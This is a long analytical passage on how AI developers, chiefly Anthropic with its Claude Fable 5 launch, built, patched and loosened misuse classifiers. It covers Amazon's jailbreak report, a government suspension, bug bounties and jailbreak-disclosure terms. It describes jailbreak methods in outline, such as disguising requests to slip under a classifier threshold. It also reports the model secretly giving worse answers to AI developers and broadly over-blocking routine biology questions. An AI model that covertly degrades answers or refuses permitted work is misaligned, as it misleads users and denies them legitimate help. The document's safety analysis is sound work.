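Anthropic says its own policy led it to invest in systemic safeguards. In February 2026, the company wrote that it had developed its input and output classifiers to meet the policy's ASL-3 standard. It had intended the policy as an "internal forcing function" that would make staff treat certain safeguards as launch requirements.

Such a rule can change the commercial calculation. If a company can't release its next model without a good classifier, the people who want to release it have a reason to pay for the classifier. Let D be the profit the company would lose by holding the model back, and q the chance that it would really obey its own rule and do so. It then invests when

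s × H + q × D > C

Suppose, as before, that the company would bear 5 of the harm and the safeguard costs 20. If a delay would cost 30, the company invests as long as q is above one half. Commercial pressure then favours robustness, contrary to the visible-fix thesis, provided that managers believe the company would keep its word.

Anthropic appears to have taken its written requirements seriously but met them with little to spare. In its standard for protecting models from theft, it expected 5 to 10 per cent of employees to work on security. When Opus 4 launched, 5.2 per cent did. On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the theft standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Both examples concern theft rather than jailbreaks, but the change to the standard shows that the company could adjust a rule shortly before it had to comply with it.

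No law required Anthropic to make the commitments in its 2023 policy. The company says it made them to discipline itself, encourage competitors to adopt similar rules, and give governments evidence that would persuade them to act.

### Conviction, liability and customers

Conviction among founders and staff is a plausible explanation for that first decision. People who write a rule to force their own company to act presumably worry that it will have other priorities later. Anthropic's spending on classifiers before they became cheap also suggests conviction. But this argument depends partly on ruling out other motives. The same policy could help a company impress officials, recruit researchers who worry about AI and reassure investors, and a sincere founder might want all of those things too.

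Fear of liability is even harder to document, because a company would be unwise to discuss it publicly. It probably wasn't the main reason for guarding against mass-casualty weapons, since a company can't lose more than it is worth, however large the damages. After a smaller disaster, a company that had acknowledged the danger in a published policy may find it harder to defend weak safeguards in court. That risk gives companies a reason to build good safeguards once they have published such a policy, but it also gives them a reason not to publish one.

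The companies' documents mention business customers mainly as people whom the safeguards might inconvenience. Anthropic lets vetted organisations apply for exemptions from some classifiers and collects complaints about false positives. OpenAI says it may delay a release or turn off features "even if it disappoints users". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that some safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

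Customers can favour a supplier with a reputation for caution. Anthropic lists several security certifications that large buyers often ask for, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001. These cover how a company protects its systems and data, and provide very little information about how hard its chatbot is to jailbreak. If large customers pushed for stronger misuse safeguards, the evidence is probably in unpublished sales negotiations.

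### Different companies under the same publicity

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy, and that some companies have built similar classifiers for bioweapons. The word "some" suggests that others have not, although every large developer could read the same news about jailbreaks and warnings about biological weapons.

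Publicity is an even weaker explanation because the companies didn't get equal amounts of it. ChatGPT attracted the best-known early jailbreaks, so OpenAI had more embarrassment to avoid, yet Anthropic published its framework first. Something inside the companies must account for at least part of the difference.

Two companies could worry equally about bioweapons and still invest differently in safeguards because of how capable their models are or how they release them. A company with less capable models has less danger to guard against. A company that lets anyone download its models, rather than selling access to them, can't make users keep a classifier attached, and Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that a model released this way might never pass the ASL-3 attack tests.

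### After Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed its general promise to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards. It now commits to delays only in certain situations involving models that could dramatically speed up research. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Another is when it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors have contained the risk of catastrophe and its safeguards are weaker than theirs.

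Anthropic argued that if a careful company pauses alone, less careful ones set the pace of development. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticized the new position as permission to release a potentially unsafe model if another company did so first. He accepted that Anthropic had developed "modestly" stronger safeguards under the old policy. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

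Anthropic's promises on misuse changed much less. It says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. These include classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, along with red-teaming, bug bounties and controlled access for trusted users. It expects to keep jailbreaks difficult but doesn't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

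The public evidence doesn't suggest that these safeguards became weaker afterwards. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic guarded Fable 5 with cybersecurity classifiers and tightened them after the Amazon report, though the American government was closely involved. The protections could still weaken. Anthropic has promised to maintain at least the 2025 standard, so it could let its current classifiers get somewhat worse without breaking that promise. In May 2026 it also revised the threshold for models that could help create new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, but didn't say in its summary whether the new threshold was easier to reach.

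Anthropic has promised to disclose important changes in its safeguards in Risk Reports every three to six months. It writes the reports itself and must submit them to outside review only when they cover the most capable models and leave out significant information.

If the safeguards have survived the rewrite, the reason may be lower costs rather than conviction. Suppose managers now think the company would never hold a model back, so that q is zero. A safeguard that costs 20 is then no longer worthwhile for a company that would bear only 5 of the harm. But by early 2026, the classifiers had become far cheaper to run. If the total cost fell from 20 to 1, the company would keep the safeguard even without a pledge.

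Anthropic wrote that it had been able to implement ASL-3 on its own and "at reasonable costs", but that this might not be true of higher levels. It kept its ASL-3 commitment and dropped the one that might have forced it to stop while competitors carried on. This suggests that a company's written commitments can get safeguards built when the burden is moderate, but are less dependable when it is very high.

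### Did effort follow pressure or danger?

The first of the four predictions was that companies would put their effort where outside pressure was greatest, even if another danger was more severe. This evidence counts against that prediction if the pressure is supposed to come from ordinary customers and journalists. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, its announcement of the new safeguards, Anthropic explained that they were not meant to address misuse unrelated to CBRN or to stop non-universal jailbreaks. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. They would not have prevented most of the role-play screenshots that embarrassed chatbot companies in 2023, and few users would have noticed if the company had not built them.

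Companies also addressed well-known jailbreaks. Neglecting them would have been the clearest evidence against the prediction. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent with known jailbreaks, the agent avoided unsafe answers about 99 per cent of the time in each of four categories, including violence and sexual content. The safeguards against biological misuse were in addition to this work.

The result weakens the thesis less if outside pressure includes pressure from officials and experts. Biological weapons were among the dangers they were watching most closely. OpenAI was working with American and British government testers, and Anthropic had consulted outside biosecurity specialists. A company could have built these safeguards to satisfy this small group without caring what the public noticed.

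The size of the danger also makes the prediction hard to test. In the original example, a company preferred to prevent a harm of 20, of which it bore half, over a harm of 100, of which it bore 5 per cent. If the larger harm were 1,000, the company's share would be 50 and its preference would reverse, even if it cared no more about the public. To distinguish self-interest from conviction, researchers would need the companies' own estimates of the harms and their shares of them, or at least their budgets and the safety proposals they turned down. The companies have published none of these for their misuse safeguards, so the evidence for internal motives is mainly the order of events and the companies' own statements.

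## Claude Fable 5: a public jailbreak, a government order and a new classifier

The companies keep their safety budgets private, but Anthropic had to deal with its problems with Claude Fable 5 largely in public. It launched the model in June 2026 with broad, unpopular safeguards, then patched a reported jailbreak while trying to get a government order lifted. Over the next few months, it reduced the number of requests it blocked.

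### A launch with a wide safety margin

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. In the month before, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards against cyber misuse by moving staff from other teams. It also set a much wider safety margin than at any earlier launch, meaning that it blocks more requests that are probably harmless.

As an invented example of what the margin does, suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for danger, and plainly worded dangerous requests score above 70. If the company blocks only requests that score above 70, an attacker can get an answer by disguising a request so that its score drops from 80 to 60. Blocking everything above 40 would stop the disguised request, but it would also block every harmless request that scores between 40 and 70.

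Anthropic set the classifier's blocking threshold for biology so low that it blocked almost every question in the field. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while the classifier improved. Blocking so broadly let Anthropic start selling the model's other abilities straight away, but biologists' questions went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

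Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions on average. In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company's weapons classifiers had flagged only 0.05 per cent of requests. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests, but Fable 5's users probably ran into the safeguards far more often than users in the earlier trial did. Anthropic also found that when Fable 5's classifiers were on, Opus 4.8 was answering the questions in cyber tests, so Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8.

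Anthropic also began keeping business customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it admitted that this had "real costs" with customers. According to the same statement, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak.

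Users complained within hours. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz set off the biology safeguards with standard cancer terminology, according to *Claude Fable 5* (ilsoftware.it, 2026). In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi described the range of biology questions that sent users to the weaker model as "sometimes comically" broad.

The most controversial safeguard concerned AI development rather than weapons or hacking. Fable 5 gave deliberately worse answers to people developing their own advanced AI systems, without telling them. On 10 June, a day after the launch, Anthropic kept the restriction but said it would tell users when it applied and send those requests to Opus 4.8, as Fortune (2026) reported.

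### How far a jailbreak gets

Anthropic grades jailbreaks by what users obtain with them. In its description of the cyber safeguards, requests range from harmless ones, to ambiguous ones such as looking for software vulnerabilities, to plainly harmful ones such as building a chain of exploits. The classifiers should block the ambiguous and harmful requests, along with the safety margin.

A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request within the safety margin or, sometimes, an ambiguous one. Narrow harmful jailbreaks rank above minor ones, and universal jailbreaks rank above both. On the invented scale, someone who disguises a request that deserves a score of 50 so that it scores 35 has bypassed the classifier but probably hasn't obtained anything dangerous.

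The distinction is useful because outsiders often report only that a jailbreak happened. Schneier (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks had failed within days, which could describe any of the three grades.

However, Anthropic can grade a jailbreak as "minor" whether it unlocks a harmless debugging question or a search for vulnerabilities, whose results can help attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic also assigns the grade itself, and it had good reason to want a low one when Amazon's report arrived.

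### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told the company. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter, and they encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those of Anthropic's competitors.

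At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source said that on Friday afternoon the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The order, which threatened criminal and civil penalties, barred foreign nationals from using either model without government approval, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check anyone's nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

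The jailbreak was probably not the only reason for the order. The White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to a source quoted in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic said officials hadn't raised this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak. The administration had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, over a foreign organisation's access to Mythos, according to *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon, after a dispute over military uses of its models led the government to label it a supply-chain risk.

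Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks reached an impasse on Tuesday. According to press accounts, officials demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no AI company knows how to build. Willison quoted a report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that an "attitude fix" might be enough.

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after nearly three weeks offline.

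### Whether Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI czar, posted an account on X on 13 June that favoured the administration. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak of the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the full cyber abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that when Amodei declined, the government "reluctantly" imposed the controls. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes the opening of the post and summarises the rest, and its summary matches the one in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

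Sacks gave a secondhand account, which he presented as what he believed after "a number of conversations with folks inside and outside government". But an official also told Axios that the administration had spent hours on Friday trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to pull the model.

Anthropic's account differs mainly on how much it knew and how serious the problem was. It said that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the order gave no details of the security concern. It also said that the vulnerabilities it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled models for flaws of this size, no leading company could release anything.

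This is an argument for leaving the model up, so the two sides largely agree that Anthropic declined to withdraw it. Sacks's claim that it also declined to fix the jailbreak is less persuasive. Anthropic could have switched Fable 5 off in 90 minutes, but it could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier in that time. It may have had longer, because Amazon had already been in touch, though Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, found it unclear when that contact began. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

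In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi agrees with Anthropic that there was no real jailbreak, but thinks the company should have taken Fable 5 down when the White House asked. He argues that in an emergency, a government needs to be able to get such a model offline first and debate it afterwards.

Anthropic later produced better evidence of how serious the jailbreak was. It tested weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that many of them could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration of the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. About 100 security professionals made a similar point about other models' abilities in an open letter opposing the controls.

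These comparisons show that the examples in Amazon's report gave nobody a new ability, but they are weaker evidence about what the technique could do. By Kahn's account, the researchers gave Fable 5 code with known vulnerabilities, and it isn't surprising that weaker models could find those too. Mythos had worried officials because it could find flaws that specialists had missed for decades. If the technique had worked on code with flaws like those, an attacker would have gained an ability Opus 4.8 couldn't provide. Sacks seems to have had this possibility in mind when he argued that a bypass to a cyberweapon was bound to be serious. Anthropic said the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but a test on harder code would have been more convincing than one on the code in the report.

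### What the new classifier repaired

Anthropic worked with the government on the new classifier, which the company says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. In the rest, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic didn't say how many additional harmless requests the classifier flags during ordinary coding and debugging.

The extra false positives were predictable. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had read Amazon's report for Anthropic, wrote in June that the problem "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. A programmer repairing a program and an attacker trying to break into it both need to know where it is vulnerable, and they may ask in much the same words. Anthropic did block the technique, but the false positives made the model less useful to defenders, much as she had predicted.

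The classifier resembles a systemic improvement because it judges the task, but it also resembles a patch because it came in response to one report. Anthropic's 99 per cent figure applies only to "the specific technique", so it is hard to tell how broadly the classifier works in practice. Some of Peng and colleagues' rapid-response defences did much worse on altered attacks than on familiar ones.

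Anthropic says that government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its safeguards from before and after the repair and found them "extraordinarily strong". This is weak evidence that the repair improved anything, because the researchers may have thought as highly of the old safeguards as of the new ones.

The new classifier also may not prevent much harm. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. A user who tries the Amazon technique on similar code may still get the answer unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene. The classifier would help more with difficult code, where only Fable 5 could find the flaws, but if that was the danger, Anthropic was too quick to call the jailbreak minor.

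The visible-fix thesis gives a plausible explanation for the repair. In the toy model, suppose Anthropic thought the new classifier would prevent harm worth only 2 but cost 20 in staff time and annoyed programmers. It wouldn't build the classifier even if it bore all of the harm. But it would if the government kept the product off the market and this cost the company 200. The company also needs a result that outsiders can understand, and "over 99%" is a very good one. It appears in the standfirst of *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

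The thesis explains the launch safeguards much less well. Anthropic doubled the staff and widened the margin before anyone had publicly jailbroken Fable 5, and it knew that the wide margin would annoy customers. It may have wanted to reassure officials who were already nervous about Mythos, but the safeguards went well beyond what it would have needed for good publicity.

The settlement may prove more important than the classifier. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards so that officials could test both before release. It also promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it built in response. These promises make it easier for outsiders to measure robustness, and on the conditional reading of the thesis, companies invest in robustness once outsiders can measure it.

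### Fewer blocks from August onwards

Anthropic had said at launch that it would reduce false positives as quickly as it could. On 7 August it announced a new biology classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked a range of experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable 5 could now help users with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, and help doctors with more clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

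This was partly because the classifier had, according to Anthropic, become better at telling harmless questions from ones with both good and bad uses. But the company also loosened its original rule, which blocked almost everything about biology. Loosening a rule that broad could stop the classifier from flagging questions about blood tests even if its detection had barely improved.

The cyber safeguards changed on 1 September with the release of Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60 per cent fewer false positives, "in part" because users could now ask the model to find software vulnerabilities. The company still blocked exploit development and penetration testing.

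The words "in part" leave open how much of the 60 per cent came from the new permission. Suppose the old classifier blocked 100 requests in a batch of coding sessions, and 40 of them were searches for vulnerabilities. Allowing the searches would remove 40 blocks, so better detection would need to remove only 20 more to reach 60 per cent. If only 10 of the 100 were searches, better detection would need to remove 50.

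The term "false positives" makes the claim sound more like an improvement in accuracy than it was. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. In June, Anthropic intended to block searches for vulnerabilities, so letting them through is a change of policy. Anthropic describes the change more fairly elsewhere in the launch announcement, where it says that Claude Code users can expect around 60 per cent fewer interventions per session.

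There is also some evidence of better detection. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wide safety margin because the model was more capable. A wide margin normally causes more false positives, but the company reports fewer than Fable 5 had at launch, before the Amazon repair added more.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that strong cyber and biology safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with cyber blocks down by about 60 per cent and biology blocks by about 40 per cent.

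If the successive figures are comparable, about 15 of every 100 biology blocks at launch would have remained in August and 9 in November. Of every 100 cyber blocks under Fable 5's last safeguards, 40 would have remained with Fable 5.1 and 16 with Fable 5.2. These are rough estimates because Anthropic measured the changes in different products and in different ways.

### Evidence that the safeguards stayed robust

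Fewer blocks are an improvement only if the classifiers still stop as much misuse, and Anthropic's evidence for this is weaker than its evidence on false positives. In August it said it had verified that the new biology classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. The announcement gives no detection rate for either the old or the new classifier, and "generally" could allow for a sizeable decline in detection.

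For Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested the cyber safeguards itself, commissioned tests from two outside organisations, and had the security company Gray Swan run automated attacks. It reported no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. That is reassuring about the worst outcomes, but it doesn't rule out less severe jailbreaks like the Amazon one, which Anthropic considered minor. The safeguards could therefore have become noticeably easier to bypass without changing this result.

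Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. If that's right, the November reduction came from better detection, unless the company also changed what it allows. The clearest evidence would be the share of a fixed set of harmful requests and jailbreaks that each version of the classifier blocks.

The model behind the safeguards is also improving. Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own test. An engineer at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding flaws. If Fable 5.2 still lets the public search source code for vulnerabilities, as Fable 5.1 did, that permission helps both attackers and defenders more than it did in September, even if the classifier is equally robust.

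### Did complaints loosen the safeguards?

The third prediction is that a company will loosen its safeguards, letting more misuse through, when enough customers complain. Anthropic's customers did complain. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. The September changes addressed a major criticism from developers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). But Anthropic had planned to reduce false positives from the start, so the complaints may have affected how quickly it did so more than whether it did.

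The prediction fits cybersecurity best. In June the government took Fable 5 off the market after Amazon got it to find vulnerabilities. Less than three months later, Anthropic let everyone use Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities in source code. Some attackers will presumably use this ability, so the change counts as loosening on the strict definition. It may still have been a good decision. Moussouris had argued all along that defenders needed the ability, and Anthropic already allowed it on Opus 5. Officials probably knew about the change, because Anthropic had promised them testing arrangements.

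Anthropic's handling of data retention fits the prediction even better. In June, the company had justified keeping customers' data for 30 days as a way to study and stop jailbreaks. In September, it announced a replacement, to be phased in from the autumn, that would keep the data in storage controlled by the customer. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. Anthropic presented this as a response to customer feedback. The classifiers still ran, and the eligible customers were probably not the most likely attackers, but the company temporarily gave up some of its ability to spot misuse after the fact. Customers had noticed the retention rule and disliked it, but hardly anyone outside Anthropic could have known about the jailbreaks it helped to catch.

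Biology research is the best evidence against the prediction. Scientists complained from the first day, and in November Anthropic was still sending most of their research questions to a weaker model, though no published rule required it. But Anthropic was working with the government on biology access, so it may not have felt free to relax the block. It had also begun giving vetted life scientists access to Mythos, which gave some of the customers with the strongest complaints a way around the public safeguard.

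## Bug bounties and the handling of reported jailbreaks

Amazon's researchers could take their jailbreak of Fable 5 straight to Anthropic because Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Most people who find a jailbreak have no such contacts and depend on whatever reporting channel the company offers. A company that pays strangers to look for jailbreaks may want to learn about weaknesses it has missed, but it may also want to announce that many experts tried and failed to break its safeguards.

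### How a jailbreak bounty works

Anthropic ran its May 2025 bounty with HackerOne, a company that manages bounties. Anthropic invited participants from its 2024 programme and took applications from people with a record of breaking language models. It said it restricted entry to give timely feedback. Participants attacked an unreleased version of the constitutional classifiers running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

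The top reward was $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak, up from $15,000 for the prototype. A universal jailbreak here meant a technique that consistently got past Claude's safeguards on many topics and could help with CBRN misuse.

Prizes like these can pay poorly. Active participants in the prototype bounty averaged roughly 26 hours each. If the full $15,000 went to anyone who succeeded and nobody else got anything, a participant with a 1-in-20 chance of success could expect $750, or about $29 an hour. One with a 1-in-100 chance could expect under $6 an hour. So if the safeguard improves and the prize stays the same, people who work for money have less reason to keep looking, even though the remaining flaws take longer to find. A company can raise the prize, as Anthropic did, or pay for partial successes.

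OpenAI has run private bounties on biological misuse of ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At both companies, researchers have to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have reported jailbreaks to developers. The company then grades each submission against criteria the researcher can't see.

OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty to the public in March 2026, but it excludes jailbreaks. It covers problems such as text on a web page that hijacks a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* quotes the company advising people interested in jailbreaks to apply to its private campaigns "when they arise".

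A qualifying flaw also needs a clear set of steps that would fix it. OpenAI said it was paying for bug fixes and "cannot reward requests for general product improvements", according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. It may make exceptions for other flaws that lead directly to user harm, but these need a specific remedy too. The rule is practical because staff can check whether a specific repair works, but it also steers outside researchers towards the flaws that are easiest to patch. A researcher who showed that a model's refusals fail in a dozen unrelated ways would have found something more important than most single bugs, but might have no specific remedy to offer.

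### What a bounty without a winner shows

When nobody wins a bounty, the company can publish how many people took part and how many hours they spent as evidence of robustness. It also gets all the failed and partly successful attempts, which are probably more useful to its engineers. The prototype bounty had no winner, but it exposed the software fault that let flagged text through.

The May 2025 bounty looks more like a final check. It closed on 18 May, four days before Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards with Claude Opus 4. That would have been enough time to adjust a threshold or fix a software fault, but hardly enough to redesign a classifier if someone had found a serious weakness on the last day. However, Anthropic moved the participants to a new bounty on Opus 4 the day the model came out, which suggests it wanted more than a good result for the launch.

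Bounties also miss vulnerabilities. Outside experts broke Anthropic's two-stage classifier although the bounty participants had not, so the bounty's result depended on who took part and what methods they used, as well as on how robust the classifier was.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to grade submissions harshly, because they like to say that their models withstood outside testing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that these developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act.

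This testimony comes from people who want a different system, and a tester may overrate a finding for much the same reason that a company underrates it. But when the criteria are secret, nobody else can tell whether the tester overrated the finding or the company underrated it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that companies publish criteria detailed enough for an outside biologist or security expert to apply. They would also let researchers appeal to an independent expert and have companies publish how often they overruled that expert.

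Anthropic has published embarrassing results as well as flattering ones, and on balance its bounties seem to be real attempts to find jailbreaks in the subjects they cover. Its announcements of the results are weaker evidence, because outsiders see a count of successes as judged by the company.

### What researchers may publish

Three of the channels accept jailbreaks on quite different terms.

| Channel | Who can report | Does it pay? | What the researcher may publish |
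|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CBRN bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Yes, up to $25,000 in May 2025 | Nothing about a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent |
| OpenAI's biology bounties | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Yes | The NDA covers prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Anthropic's cyber channel for Fable 5 | Anyone | No | Findings, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |

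Companies have a good reason to want secrecy at first, because anyone can use a working jailbreak once it is published, until the company fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this. They also cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and to plan attacks. Such a group could use a published technique within hours.

Critics of AI companies' bug bounty NDAs object mainly to how long the secrecy lasts and whom researchers are barred from telling. Anthropic's restriction applies to "even resolved ones", meaning jailbreaks it has already fixed. Software researchers traditionally wait a few months before publishing a flaw, but they can tell other affected companies in the meantime. It isn't clear that the AI companies' NDAs allow a researcher to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

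That could matter a good deal. Suppose attackers are using a private jailbreak five times a day on each of three companies' models, and a researcher reports it to one of them, which repairs it. If the researcher also tells the other two, and each needs two days for its own repair, attackers get 20 more harmful uses out of those two models. If the other two find the jailbreak by themselves 190 days later and then take two days, attackers get 1,920. (The numbers are invented.)

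The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so these companies can tell each other about a jailbreak even if an NDA silences the researcher who reported it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the second company in the example would learn of the jailbreak in two days or six months.

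A better argument for secrecy even after a repair is that the repaired guard model may still miss an altered version of the jailbreak, and an expert might work out the alteration from a fairly general description. For CBRN weapons, that would be a serious risk to take for a more informative research paper. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an NDA that would address most of this problem. It would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but let researchers describe their work at a high level after a repair or a reasonable waiting period. It would also let them tell governments and other affected companies.

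The difficult case is a jailbreak that the company still hasn't fixed when the waiting period ends. A deadline gives a slow company a reason to hurry, but if the company misses it, publication helps attackers. The pressure doesn't always work. Futurism reports that computer scientists at Ben-Gurion University found that a technique still worked on many leading models more than seven months after its discovery. It would be reasonable to allow longer delays for biological weapons than for most software attacks, and to have someone other than the developer decide when a delay is no longer justified.

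Strict NDAs may also put off some of the people a company most wants to hear from. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 biology bounty, users of the forum Hacker News complained that participants couldn't speak publicly and had no recourse if the company rejected their work. One was very interested in the subject but said signing was "a lot to ask". Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation about its faults when it might not even pay. We can't tell from forum complaints how many good researchers stayed away, but losing even a few would hurt a company's search. Only four people got through all eight questions in Anthropic's public demonstration.

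### Companies that don't take reports

Researchers outside the bounty programmes have fewer options. Posting a CBRN jailbreak on social media would be dangerous, and looking for one breaks the developers' usage rules. Companies' legal protections for security researchers may not cover this work, because many companies exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. OpenAI also bans accounts that repeatedly probe its biological safeguards, and an honest tester's account could look much like a malicious user's.

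In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for jailbreak reports. Google, Meta and xAI (now called SpaceXAI) left jailbreaks out of their vulnerability programmes. They tried the feedback tools that Google recommends instead, which let them give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form about unlawful content. Neither tool let them describe the method behind the answer. The thumbs-down produced no acknowledgement, and the form came with a warning that Google might take no action.

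xAI asks people to email its safety team about problems with its models. Barton-Cooper did so in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, and attached redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He got an automated reply and nothing else. Somebody at xAI may have read the message and fixed the weakness, but Barton-Cooper had no way to know. A researcher in that position may reasonably conclude that publishing is the only way to get the company's attention.

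Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. A company that acknowledges a report creates a record that it knew about a danger, and legal scholars warned in 2024 that such records could help plaintiffs prove negligence. In the toy model, stronger liability raises s, the share of the harm that a company bears, and so encourages investment. If courts punish companies only for dangers they knew about, a company could also lower s by not finding out about them.

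The evidence that this has happened is weak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill, SB 3444, that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, and later withdrew its support. This shows that OpenAI worries about lawsuits. But OpenAI is one of the two companies that accept reports, so that worry can't be decisive. xAI's silence could be due to disorganisation.

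Researchers can sometimes report jailbreaks through a third party. The CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has passed reports of software flaws to affected companies since 1988 and publishes notices once the companies have had time to make repairs. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, a notice it published in April 2025, describes techniques that affected several companies' chatbots. In July 2026, a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like a permanent organisation of this kind for AI, which would grade reports, tell every affected company at once, and pay researchers from a fund supplied by the developers. The organisation would still depend on companies such as xAI responding when contacted.

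### Anthropic's closed and open channels

Anthropic opened its cyber channel after the government order that had taken Fable 5 offline. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA and may also report it to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave contrast this with the tightly restricted CBRN programme, and attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the danger.

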